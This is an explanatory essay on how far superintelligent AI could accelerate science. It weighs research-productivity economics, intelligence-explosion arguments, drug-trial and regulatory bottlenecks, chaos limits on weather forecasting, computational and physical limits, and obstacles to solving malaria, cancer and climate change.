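$A$ is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. $\dot A$ is how much $A$ rises in a year, so $\dot A/A$ is the growth rate of technology. $S$ is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale.

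The exponent $\lambda$ is probably below 1, because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work. If it is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises growth by only 68%. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder research gets as knowledge accumulates, which happens because people tend to find the easy ideas first. If $\beta$ is 2.4, then once technology has doubled, the same number of researchers produces less than a fifth of the growth it did before.

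If research effort grows at a steady rate $g_S$, the growth of technology settles at the rate where the extra researchers just make up for the extra difficulty:

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda\, g_S}{\beta}$$

With these exponents, research effort that grows 4% a year improves technology by 1.25% a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

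### Why chips need 18 times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known evidence that research gets harder. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In a 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by a skilled worker's wage to find how many researchers the money could have hired. The result depends on which spending they count. Counting only the share of each firm's spending that its patents suggest went into semiconductors gives a factor of 8, while the same method applied to Intel alone gives 347.

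The pattern extends beyond chips. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has fallen by more than 40%. Growth per researcher has therefore fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. For new drugs, research productivity has halved about every 20 years.

Chips are one of the easier cases. Each doubling of transistor density made the next only about 14% harder, but there were more than 20 doublings, so the difficulty rose 18-fold in total. Ignoring crowding, Bloom and colleagues put $\beta$ at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. At 3.4, each doubling of productivity makes the next more than ten times as hard.

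These figures measure ideas by percentage improvements, so Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Some of the decline could also come from companies spending more of their research budgets on defending their market position. The trend also varies by field, and in some areas of cancer research, productivity rose for about a decade after 1975 before it fell.

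### A century of progress in a decade

AI could overcome this trend if the supply of artificial researchers grew fast enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that it probably will, and that a century's worth of technological progress could then take less than ten years. The argument has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
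2. The total cognitive labor of AI systems grows about 25-fold a year. The computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work at a given level of ability.
3. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort will grow at close to AI's rate.
4. This growth is more than enough to overcome diminishing returns.

The fourth step uses the idea production function, with $\lambda$ at 0.75 and $\beta$ at 2.4. A century of growth at 1.25% a year would make technology about 3.5 times as productive. To fit that into a decade, technology has to improve ten times as fast. Because of crowding, research effort must immediately rise by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5. Effort must then grow by 40% a year, instead of 4%, to keep up the pace as research gets harder. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another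 29, for a total increase of about 620 times.

This is a low bar for AI, since a quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a conservative scenario in which developers can no longer train larger models by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not set off a feedback loop in software. In that scenario, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. According to the equation, this growth would produce more than 300 years of progress. The decade starts when AI matches human researchers, or possibly a few years later.

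Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to carry out experiments. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace $S$ with

$$C^{0.7}\,P^{0.3}$$

where $C$ is cognitive labor and $P$ stands for physical labor and equipment. The exponent 0.7 comes from labor's share of research spending in the US. If $P$ doesn't grow at all, $C$ has to increase about 9,800-fold to produce the century of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the growth in their conservative scenario.

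### Can thinking replace laboratories?

The margin is so wide that the exact growth rate of AI hardly matters. The conclusion depends much more on the assumption that more thinking can always make up for a lack of other resources. According to the formula, researchers with a tenth of today's laboratories could do just as well with 2.7 times as much thinking. That may be true of some theoretical work, but it is hard to believe of cancer research.

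In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) instead assume that intelligence and physical work are complements, meaning that each needs the other. A better recipe, for example, still needs a cook. In their model of the economy, the benefit of more intelligence levels off unless physical inputs also grow.

The same assumption would change the result for research. Suppose that

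$$\frac{1}{S} = \frac{0.7}{C} + \frac{0.3}{P}$$

with all three quantities equal to 1 today. If $P$ stays the same, even infinite thinking can't raise research effort more than 3.3-fold. To reach the required 620-fold increase, the world would need at least 186 times as much physical labor and equipment for research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss another version of the equation, suggested by Phil Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. This could happen if researchers ran out of work they could do in parallel. Ten million times as much effort would then raise growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13-fold. In the original equation, the same increase in effort would raise growth almost 180,000-fold, before allowing for research getting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their case is no longer clear under Trammell's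 version.

Past data can't show which equation is right, because nobody has ever seen research effort grow ten million-fold in a decade. The value of $\lambda$ is also uncertain. It may be closer to 1 for AI than for people, since some of the apparent crowding among human researchers seems to come from a growing profession having to hire less able ones. But it could be lower if copies of one AI keep having the same ideas.

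MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think that physical limits won't prevent a century of progress in a decade. AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of work on designing the best possible experiments. The rewards for building more laboratories and robots would also be enormous. Average progress could be very fast even if some fields stood still, because mathematics, computer science and computational biology need few experiments. This last point supports their conclusion, but a century of progress, averaged across fields, could include very little progress in medicine.

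### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei avoids relying on an average by asking how much more intelligence would help with each particular task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, by analogy with the economists' returns to labor or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow gains little from another brilliant theorist. Amodei lists five factors that can limit the returns:

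- The speed of the outside world: experiments, construction and communication with people take time.
- The need for data: clever theories are of little use if nobody has the measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and governments limit what anyone can do.
- Physical laws: nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

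Amodei still expects very high returns in biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, that are made about once a year. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and so achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

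He is very skeptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in a single year, because the outside world moves slowly. Researchers often need the result of one experiment to plan the next. Suppose a project needs 12 rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months and followed by two months of thinking. It would take eight years. An AI that thought instantly would cut this to six years. If it also designed the experiments so well that six rounds were enough, the project would take three years. Better thinking can therefore save more time than faster thinking, but some rounds will still be needed as long as some questions can't be answered by logic alone.

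Human constraints include both rules that protect people and rules that only cause delay. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its advisory meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this was partly because the FDA had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Even if an AI had written the entire application in a minute, it would still have had to wait. Amodei assumes that an aligned AI would not break the law to save time, though it could help people find better rules. He therefore expects AI to face many obstacles at first and gradually find ways around them.

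### An 11-year drug program

Suppose a drug takes 11 years to develop, with four years for discovery and laboratory testing and seven for human trials and approval. If AI makes discovery and laboratory testing ten times as fast and changes nothing else, development takes 0.4 + 7 = 7.4 years, which is only about 1.5 times as fast as before. The table shows what happens when the trials change as well.

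| Change | Discovery (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 0.4 | 7 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Discovery ten times as fast, and overlapping trial phases save two years | 0.4 | 5 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Discovery ten times as fast, and trials take half as long | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
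| Discovery ten times as fast, and trials take one year | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 7.9 |

Halving the length of the trials would save 3.5 years by itself, almost as much as making discovery ten times as fast.

Seven years for trials is realistic, if slightly short. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes 7–8 years to get through the regulatory process in the US and the EU. With eight years of trials, the speed-up from faster discovery falls to 1.4. Discovery time varies more. If discovery takes six years and trials take seven, the speed-up is 1.7.

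One-year trials are possible only for exceptional drugs. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a large study to tell whether they work at all. Suppose that 20% of patients die without treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers this to 18%, a standard trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group. For a drug that lowers it to 10%, about 200 are enough. If AI finds much better drugs, their trials will also be easier. The mRNA COVID vaccines received approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

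But smaller trials are not always much shorter. If doctors want to know how many patients are alive after five years, they have to wait five years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival. This is especially hard for anti-aging drugs. Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within a decade without yet knowing they had done so.

With enough patients, doctors and money, testing ten times as many drugs at the same time could lead to about ten times as many approved drugs, though the first one wouldn't arrive sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better candidates raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, the number of new drugs would triple without any more trials.

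The length of trials matters even more when researchers have to learn from failure. A cure that needs three attempts, each based on the results of the last, takes 33 years at today's pace and about 22 with faster discovery. If each trial also takes only one year, the total falls to just over four years. Amodei's forecast for medicine therefore depends on much faster trials, which he expects for drugs that work very well.

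### Does Amodei expect too much or too little?

Some critics think Amodei overrates intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) puts more weight on human imperfections and on institutional and legal constraints. If this is right, AI could yield many promising drugs but improve health only modestly.

A more basic objection is that intelligence may have a limit. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes the conjecture that making a mind more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than building a tower higher. Once the ball is almost perfectly round, further work makes little difference. The comparison fits some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe. But biologists took 25 years to see what they could do with CRISPR, so human science doesn't seem close to such a limit.

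Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that the dramatic fall in the cost of computing brought only moderate economic growth. The IQ evidence covers a narrow range of minds. The history of computing is more relevant because it shows how little abundant, cheap computing can achieve when everything around it changes slowly, but earlier computers could not plan an experiment or decide what to do with the results.

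Other critics think Amodei underrates AI's ability to get around the bottlenecks. His essay describes millions of machines somewhat better than the best humans, and looks at the next five to ten years. The critics argue that in that time AI could become far more intelligent and more numerous, and could design robots that run experiments much faster than people can. The world would then be putting more intellectual work into removing each bottleneck than it has ever put into any subject, so they think it is hard to be confident that all the bottlenecks would remain. Amodei replies in a footnote that AI will probably keep improving itself, but that factors other than intelligence will increasingly limit what it can do.

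The critics' argument is strongest for laboratory delays, because robots can work at night and run thousands of experiments at once, and a good simulation could make many experiments unnecessary. The argument is weaker for long trials in people. A simulation might correctly predict a drug's side effects over ten years, but regulators would have little reason to trust it until someone had compared similar predictions with what happened to real patients. Researchers could save years by using old medical records for some of that comparison, but no such records exist for an entirely new kind of treatment.

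### When reviewers can't keep up

Faster research also creates more work for the people who check it. Scientists use the server arXiv to share papers before journals review them. On October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month. The announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose in the cap's first month, to 42,152, a record at the time, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

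The moderators mostly check whether a paper is suitable for the server, which takes far less work than checking whether it is right. If they are already struggling, reviewers who check whether papers are right will likely struggle more. Doubling the number of papers also doesn't double knowledge, because someone still has to find the good ones. AI can help with this, most reliably where a computer can check the result. A proof checker can verify a proof that nobody understands yet, but no comparable program can check a claim about a new drug.

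Amodei warns that without reform, AI will "jam or overload" the system for approving drugs. Suppose an agency can review 100 applications a year and AI raises the number it receives to 200. The backlog grows by 100 a year, so after five years a new application waits five years for review, which is longer than the 3.6 years that faster discovery saved in the drug example.

Agencies could hire more reviewers and use AI to help them. Amodei also wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some tests, such as those used to choose doses or to check a drug's toxicity in several animal species. Otherwise, companies may have to keep running tests for years after better methods have made them unnecessary.

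## Limits that more intelligence cannot remove

A government can ease some limits by hiring more reviewers or changing its rules for testing drugs. Others come from mathematics, physics or a lack of evidence and would remain for any intellect, though they rule out less than people often suppose.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. Suppose the error starts at $\delta$, grows at a rate $\lambda$, and makes a forecast useless once it reaches $\Delta$. The forecast is then useful for a time

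$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

which physicists call the prediction horizon. If errors double every two days, $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the horizon by about 20 days, because an error has to double about ten times to grow a thousandfold. Gaining another 20 days would take measurements a million times as accurate as the original ones.

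A more intelligent forecaster could design better instruments, which would reduce $\delta$, or ask a question that tolerates a larger error. But $\lambda$ depends only on the system being studied. Even so, this formula sets no final limit, since accurate enough measurements would allow a forecast for any date.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that the atmosphere can't be predicted beyond a fixed horizon, however small the initial error. Weather systems thousands of kilometers across last for days, while clouds change within minutes or hours. Errors double faster at smaller scales and then spread to larger ones, so measuring finer details extends the forecast by less and less. If the first improvement adds a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter and so on, all the improvements together can never add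 more than two days. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that this fixed horizon is what Lorenz meant by the butterfly effect.

Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, put this into a formula. They assumed that an error of size $E$ grows at the rate $aE^{-\beta}$, which becomes infinite as the error shrinks to zero. The horizon is then

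$$T = \frac{\Delta^{\beta} - \delta^{\beta}}{a\beta}$$

and can't exceed $\Delta^{\beta}/(a\beta)$. Using published data from an American weather model, they estimated $a$ at 0.1 and $\beta$ at 0.63, with time in days and the largest possible error equal to 1. The table compares their formula with steady doubling every two days, counting the time until the error is as large as it can get.

| Starting error, as a share of the largest possible | Horizon with steady doubling (days) | Horizon with faster growth of small errors (days) |
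|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| 1% | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| 0.01% | 26.6 | 15.8 |
| None | Unlimited | 15.9 |

Reducing the error from 10% to 0.01% gains 20 days with steady doubling, but less than four with the other formula.

### Is two weeks really the limit?

The limit of about two weeks that meteorologists often give for forecasting daily weather is less certain than it sounds. It dates to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) called it an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations have a strict prediction horizon. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggested that errors in measuring large weather patterns may often limit forecasts more than the smallest eddies do.

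Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, but they reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of cases, adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33.

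Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. Some of the changes to those conditions also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. Four days into the forecast, the changes had reduced GraphCast's error by 62%, but they had reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%.

It is also unclear whether GraphCast reproduces the kind of error growth that worried Lorenz. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that very small errors do not grow rapidly in AI weather models. They attribute this to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The models learn the average effect of these motions on large weather patterns, without the errors that come from simulating them. A version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts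 in 24-hour steps was useful for 9.3 days. In a version with one-hour steps, errors grew much faster and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, though this version also took 24 times as many steps, each of which could add error.

Vonich and Hakim think small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather patterns in the real atmosphere too. If they are right, the limit on weather forecasting could be a month or more.

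Chaos does not rule out every long-range forecast. We can safely predict that January in Canada will be colder than July, and a city can build flood defenses without knowing the date of the next flood.

### What AI has added to hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasts were still far from their limit. Google DeepMind trained a model on global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, an improvement that would previously have taken about a decade. The model also uses much coarser data than traditional models do. Most experts had considered very fine detail essential for predicting a storm's strength, and nobody fully understands why the model doesn't need it.

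The model has also done well in live use. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, through September 6, it predicted storms' paths up to 30% more accurately at five days than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, but only kept pace with them on storm strength. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, adds that the center's blend of several models predicted that storm's strength better.

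Human forecasters still make the official hurricane forecast. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center's operations chief told AFP individual models can "wildly flip" from one update to the next. Specialists decide which models to trust. They change the forecast gradually, which sometimes makes it slightly less accurate, because officials can't keep ordering and canceling evacuations.

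An extra day of warning at this range is compatible with a two-week limit. It shows that the best human methods can fall well short of what is possible, even in a chaotic system scientists have studied for decades.

### Searches that grow too fast

Some problems are hard even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a health ministry has 60 possible sites for clinics and complicated rules about which combinations are allowed. Each site is either chosen or not, so there are $2^{60}$ combinations, or about a billion billion. A brute-force search tries them one by one, so each additional site doubles the work. Ten more years of growth at the current rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, or about $2^{33}$, so the search could handle only about 33 more sites in the same time.

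Theorists usually measure a problem's difficulty by its worst case, the hardest examples of a given size. Genewein and colleagues point out that these worst-case bounds often matter little in practice. One reason is that real problems tend to have structure that a good method can use. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points, although the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. Similarly, finding a protein's most stable shape is extremely hard in the worst case, even in simplified models, but natural proteins fold quickly, and AlphaFold predicts most of their shapes well.

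An approximate answer may also be good enough. A delivery company loses little if its route is 1% longer than the best one.

The best-known question about computational difficulty is P versus NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. As of early December 2026, nobody had determined whether the two classes are the same, despite progress that year on related problems.

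If P and NP are the same, and the method for solving NP problems is fast in practice, a computer could find any reasonably short proof almost as easily as it can check one. But a method that takes $n^{100}$ steps for a problem of size $n$ also counts as quick in theory, and it would need $10^{300}$ steps for a problem of size 1,000. If P and NP differ, no method can quickly solve every case of the hardest problems in NP, though quick methods might still solve typical cases or find good approximate answers.

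Cryptographers look for problems whose typical cases are hard to solve. A modern encryption key may have 256 bits, which gives $2^{256}$ possibilities, far too many for any conventional computer to try. A superintelligence would do better to look for a flaw in the software or persuade someone to reveal the key.

### Questions with no general method

For some problems, no method can work in every case. One example is the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a related limit on mathematics. If a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for basic arithmetic, and possible for a computer to list, then some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from it. A superintelligence could add more axioms, but the larger set would still leave other truths unprovable.

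We can infer little about any particular question from these results. Engineers regularly prove that a specific program will stop, and Gödel's theorem did not prevent the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The usual axioms can't settle some questions, such as whether there is an infinity larger than that of the whole numbers but smaller than that of the real numbers. But it is hard to think of a disease or an engineering problem that depends on the answer.

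### Energy and the speed of light

Physics limits how much any machine can compute. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. If a computer erased just one bit for each key it tried, trying every 256-bit key would take more energy than two trillion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy than this, and quantum computers could search in far fewer steps. Current chips use thousands of times Landauer's minimum for each basic operation, so they could still become much more efficient.

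The speed of light limits communication. A signal needs at least 0.13 seconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side and back. If two halves of a machine were that far apart, and each question depended on the previous answer, they could exchange only about seven questions and answers a second. Two halves in the same building could exchange millions. The delay matters for a worldwide system that has to act as one mind, but it hardly matters for a system that spends a week on a medical problem.

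Moving matter takes time and energy too, and some arrangements of it are physically impossible.

### When several theories fit the same data

Intelligence also can't replace missing evidence, one of the factors on Amodei's list. His example is particle physics, where physicists have invented many theories that fit the existing observations but lack the data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do much better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

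Probability theory shows why. Suppose theories $A$ and $B$ both try to explain the data $D$. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both theories make the same predictions about everything anyone has observed, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the data leave their relative odds unchanged. A physicist could still prefer the simpler theory, but it might be false.

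Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed to answer a question, but only to a certain minimum. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 theories is true, and each experiment has two possible outcomes. Someone who tests one theory at a time might need 999 experiments. A brilliant designer might find experiments that each eliminate half of the remaining theories, and so finish in ten. No designer could guarantee an answer in fewer. Each experiment also takes time, and in particle physics even one can require an accelerator that takes a decade to build.

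People may also have the evidence already without seeing what it means. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, but had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity in 1915. A superintelligence might find many such clues in old data.

Estimates of how much data a task needs can also be far too high. By one older estimate, forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about $10^{30}$ years of data, assuming that forecasters looked for a past day almost identical to the present one. As Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain, AI models need only about 40 years of data, partly because they learn general patterns and can apply what happened in one region to another. But they still have trouble with extreme weather unlike anything in their training data.

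Some evidence is permanently lost. If every copy of a Greek play has burned and nobody quoted it, no intellect can recover the text. More intelligence also may not resolve a disagreement over values, since the two sides may already agree on all the facts.

### What the limits say about aging

Genewein and colleagues conclude that we can rarely tell from limits like these whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as "curing" aging, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the preindustrial climate and biodiversity.

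No known law of physics forbids repairing an aging body. The body is too complex for anyone to predict in detail decades ahead, but doctors could keep measuring it and correcting what goes wrong, much as a driver steers without planning every turn of the wheel. They would need a treatment that works, even if it isn't the best possible one. Collecting the evidence would take years, which could delay a cure but wouldn't make it impossible. Whether a cure exists is still unknown, and people can only find out through biological research.

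A superintelligence might help endangered species recover, and perhaps recreate some extinct ones from preserved DNA. But if a beetle died out before anyone collected a specimen, and no trace of its DNA survives, the information needed to bring it back no longer exists.

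## Which global problems would yield, and which would not

No law of physics makes malaria deaths, extreme poverty or war inevitable, but a superintelligence might be able to remove only some of their causes. Bostrom claimed in 2003 that a superintelligence could at least help with almost any problem. This is probably true, but it is a weak claim, since a search engine can already do that. He also made the stronger claim that a superintelligence "equipped with advanced nanotechnology" could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of all kinds.

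Bostrom used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular manufacturing, an idea from Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Tiny machines would build objects by putting each molecule exactly where it belongs. Cells assemble proteins in a similar way, so some molecular machinery is clearly possible, but a factory that can make almost anything is much harder. In 1989 IBM researchers took about a day to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's logo. A gram of carbon contains about $5 \times 10^{22}$ atoms, and a machine that placed a million of them every second would take 1.6 billion years to place them all. A useful factory would therefore need an enormous number of machines, which would probably have to build copies of themselves. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms freely. Drexler replied that enzymes build molecules without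 fingers, and nobody has settled the matter by experiment.

If such factories worked, they could make medicines, houses and solar panels very cheap, but they would not help two countries agree on where their border should run.

### Six kinds of obstacle

Most unsolved problems face some mixture of six obstacles:

- Missing knowledge: nobody knows how to prevent Alzheimer's disease.
- Physical construction: engineers know how to build sewers, but many cities still don't have them.
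- Money: a clinic can't afford a drug that would cure its patients.
- Adoption: people or organizations could use a remedy but don't.
- Conflicting interests: a solution would leave someone worse off who has the power to stop it.
- Disagreement about values: people accept the same facts but want different outcomes.

Scientific ability can directly address a lack of knowledge, and it can reduce the need for construction and money by making things cheaper. Social skill can help get solutions adopted and resolve some conflicts of interest. It is less clear what either could do about values.

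Removing one obstacle may achieve little if another remains. Suppose a vaccine reaches only 40% of the people who need it and protects 75% of those it reaches. It then protects 30% of the people who need it. A perfect vaccine with the same reach would protect 40%. Doubling the reach of the existing vaccine would protect 60%.

### Cheap remedies that don't reach people

Malaria killed an estimated 634,000 people in 2025, 73% of them children under five, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures reported in Xinhua's *Malaria gains under pressure as disease changes and progress slows* (2026). A course of the standard drugs or a mosquito net costs a few dollars at most. The same article reports the WHO's estimate that the $3.55 billion available for fighting the disease met only 38% of needs. The shortfall is about $5.8 billion, roughly what the world spends on its armed forces in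 19 hours. The world could afford to close it, so the lack of money partly reflects what governments and donors choose to pay for.

Better science would still help a great deal. Malaria parasites in ten African countries have confirmed or suspected partial resistance to the main drug, and mosquitoes in 49 countries resist at least one insecticide. Amodei points out that a one-time vaccine would be much easier to distribute than a treatment people need every time they fall ill. A gene drive, a genetic change that passes to nearly all of a mosquito's offspring instead of half, could wipe out the mosquitoes without anyone reaching the patients.

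However, a gene drive depends on one political decision instead of millions of individual ones. Mosquitoes cross borders, so one country's release affects its neighbors. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government stopped a project that had released genetically modified mosquitoes as an early step toward gene drives. A superintelligence might make the technology safer and explain it better, but the government could still refuse.

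Diarrhea is an even clearer case of a known remedy going unused. It kills more than 400,000 children under five each year, mostly through dehydration, although a packet of salts and sugar to mix with water costs well under a dollar. For *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (2024), Zachary Wagner and colleagues sent actors to more than 2,000 private health providers in India to describe a sick child. Some actors showed that they wanted the salts, which made providers 27 percentage points more likely to prescribe them. Wagner and colleagues estimated that providers' mistaken belief that patients didn't want the salts explained 42% of the failures to prescribe them, while shortages of the salts explained 6% and the higher profit on other drugs 5%.

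No new medical discovery would correct that belief, but an AI that advised parents or providers might, and it would not need superhuman social skill.

### What ended smallpox

The history of smallpox shows how much both knowledge and cooperation can matter. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century, although doctors already knew how to prevent it.

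Some of the delay was due to missing knowledge. Early vaccines spoiled in the heat, and a good freeze-dried version arrived only in the 1950s. A forked needle, introduced in the 1960s, made each batch go about four times as far and took only minutes to learn to use. In Nigeria in 1966, William Foege ran short of vaccine and vaccinated only people near known cases. This stopped the outbreak, and the strategy later let many countries avoid vaccinating everyone. A superintelligence could probably have found all three improvements much sooner.

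The better tools would have achieved less against smallpox without cooperation. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958, during the Cold War, and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States supplied staff and money, and health workers in dozens of countries searched for cases from house to house. Better tools kept the cost of the final campaign, which began in 1967, to about $300 million, but governments still had to decide to cooperate.

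Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal carriers, its rash was easy to recognize, and one vaccination protected people for years. Malaria has none of these advantages. Polio is more like smallpox, and Amodei cites it as a disease that the world has nearly eradicated. Yet 70 years after the first vaccine, the wild virus persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where violence and distrust keep vaccinators away from some children.

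### Cancer

About ten million people a year die of cancer, and many of them have cancers that no doctor can cure. Greater scientific ability would therefore solve more of the problem than it would for malaria. Amodei thinks that deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more within five to ten years of powerful AI, though he expects some rare cancers to persist. He notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years.

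Some cancers already have a remedy or a known cause. Cervical cancer killed about 350,000 women in 2022, although doctors have had a vaccine against its main cause since 2006. Tobacco causes about a fifth of all cancer deaths, but more than a billion people still use it, and cigarette companies have an interest in keeping that number high. A drug that ended nicotine addiction would weaken that interest without anyone having to defeat the companies politically. It seems reasonable to expect such a drug from a much better science of the brain.

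New treatments would still have to go through trials, which can take longer than discovery. They would also have to be cheap, because most cancer patients live outside rich countries. Today's most advanced treatments, which reprogram a patient's own immune cells, can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### The ozone layer and the climate

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs. Every country has since joined, and production of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99%. But ozone over Antarctica will not return to its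 1980 level until about 2066, because the gases already released stay in the air for decades.

Scientists warned that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer and developed substitutes, but several substitutes were not ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. The treaty gave companies a reason to develop them, so cooperation also produced knowledge. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Interests conflicted only mildly, since a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them.

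Climate change is much harder because fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy. Burning them and making cement released about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the planet would warm by about 2.8°C this century under current policies.

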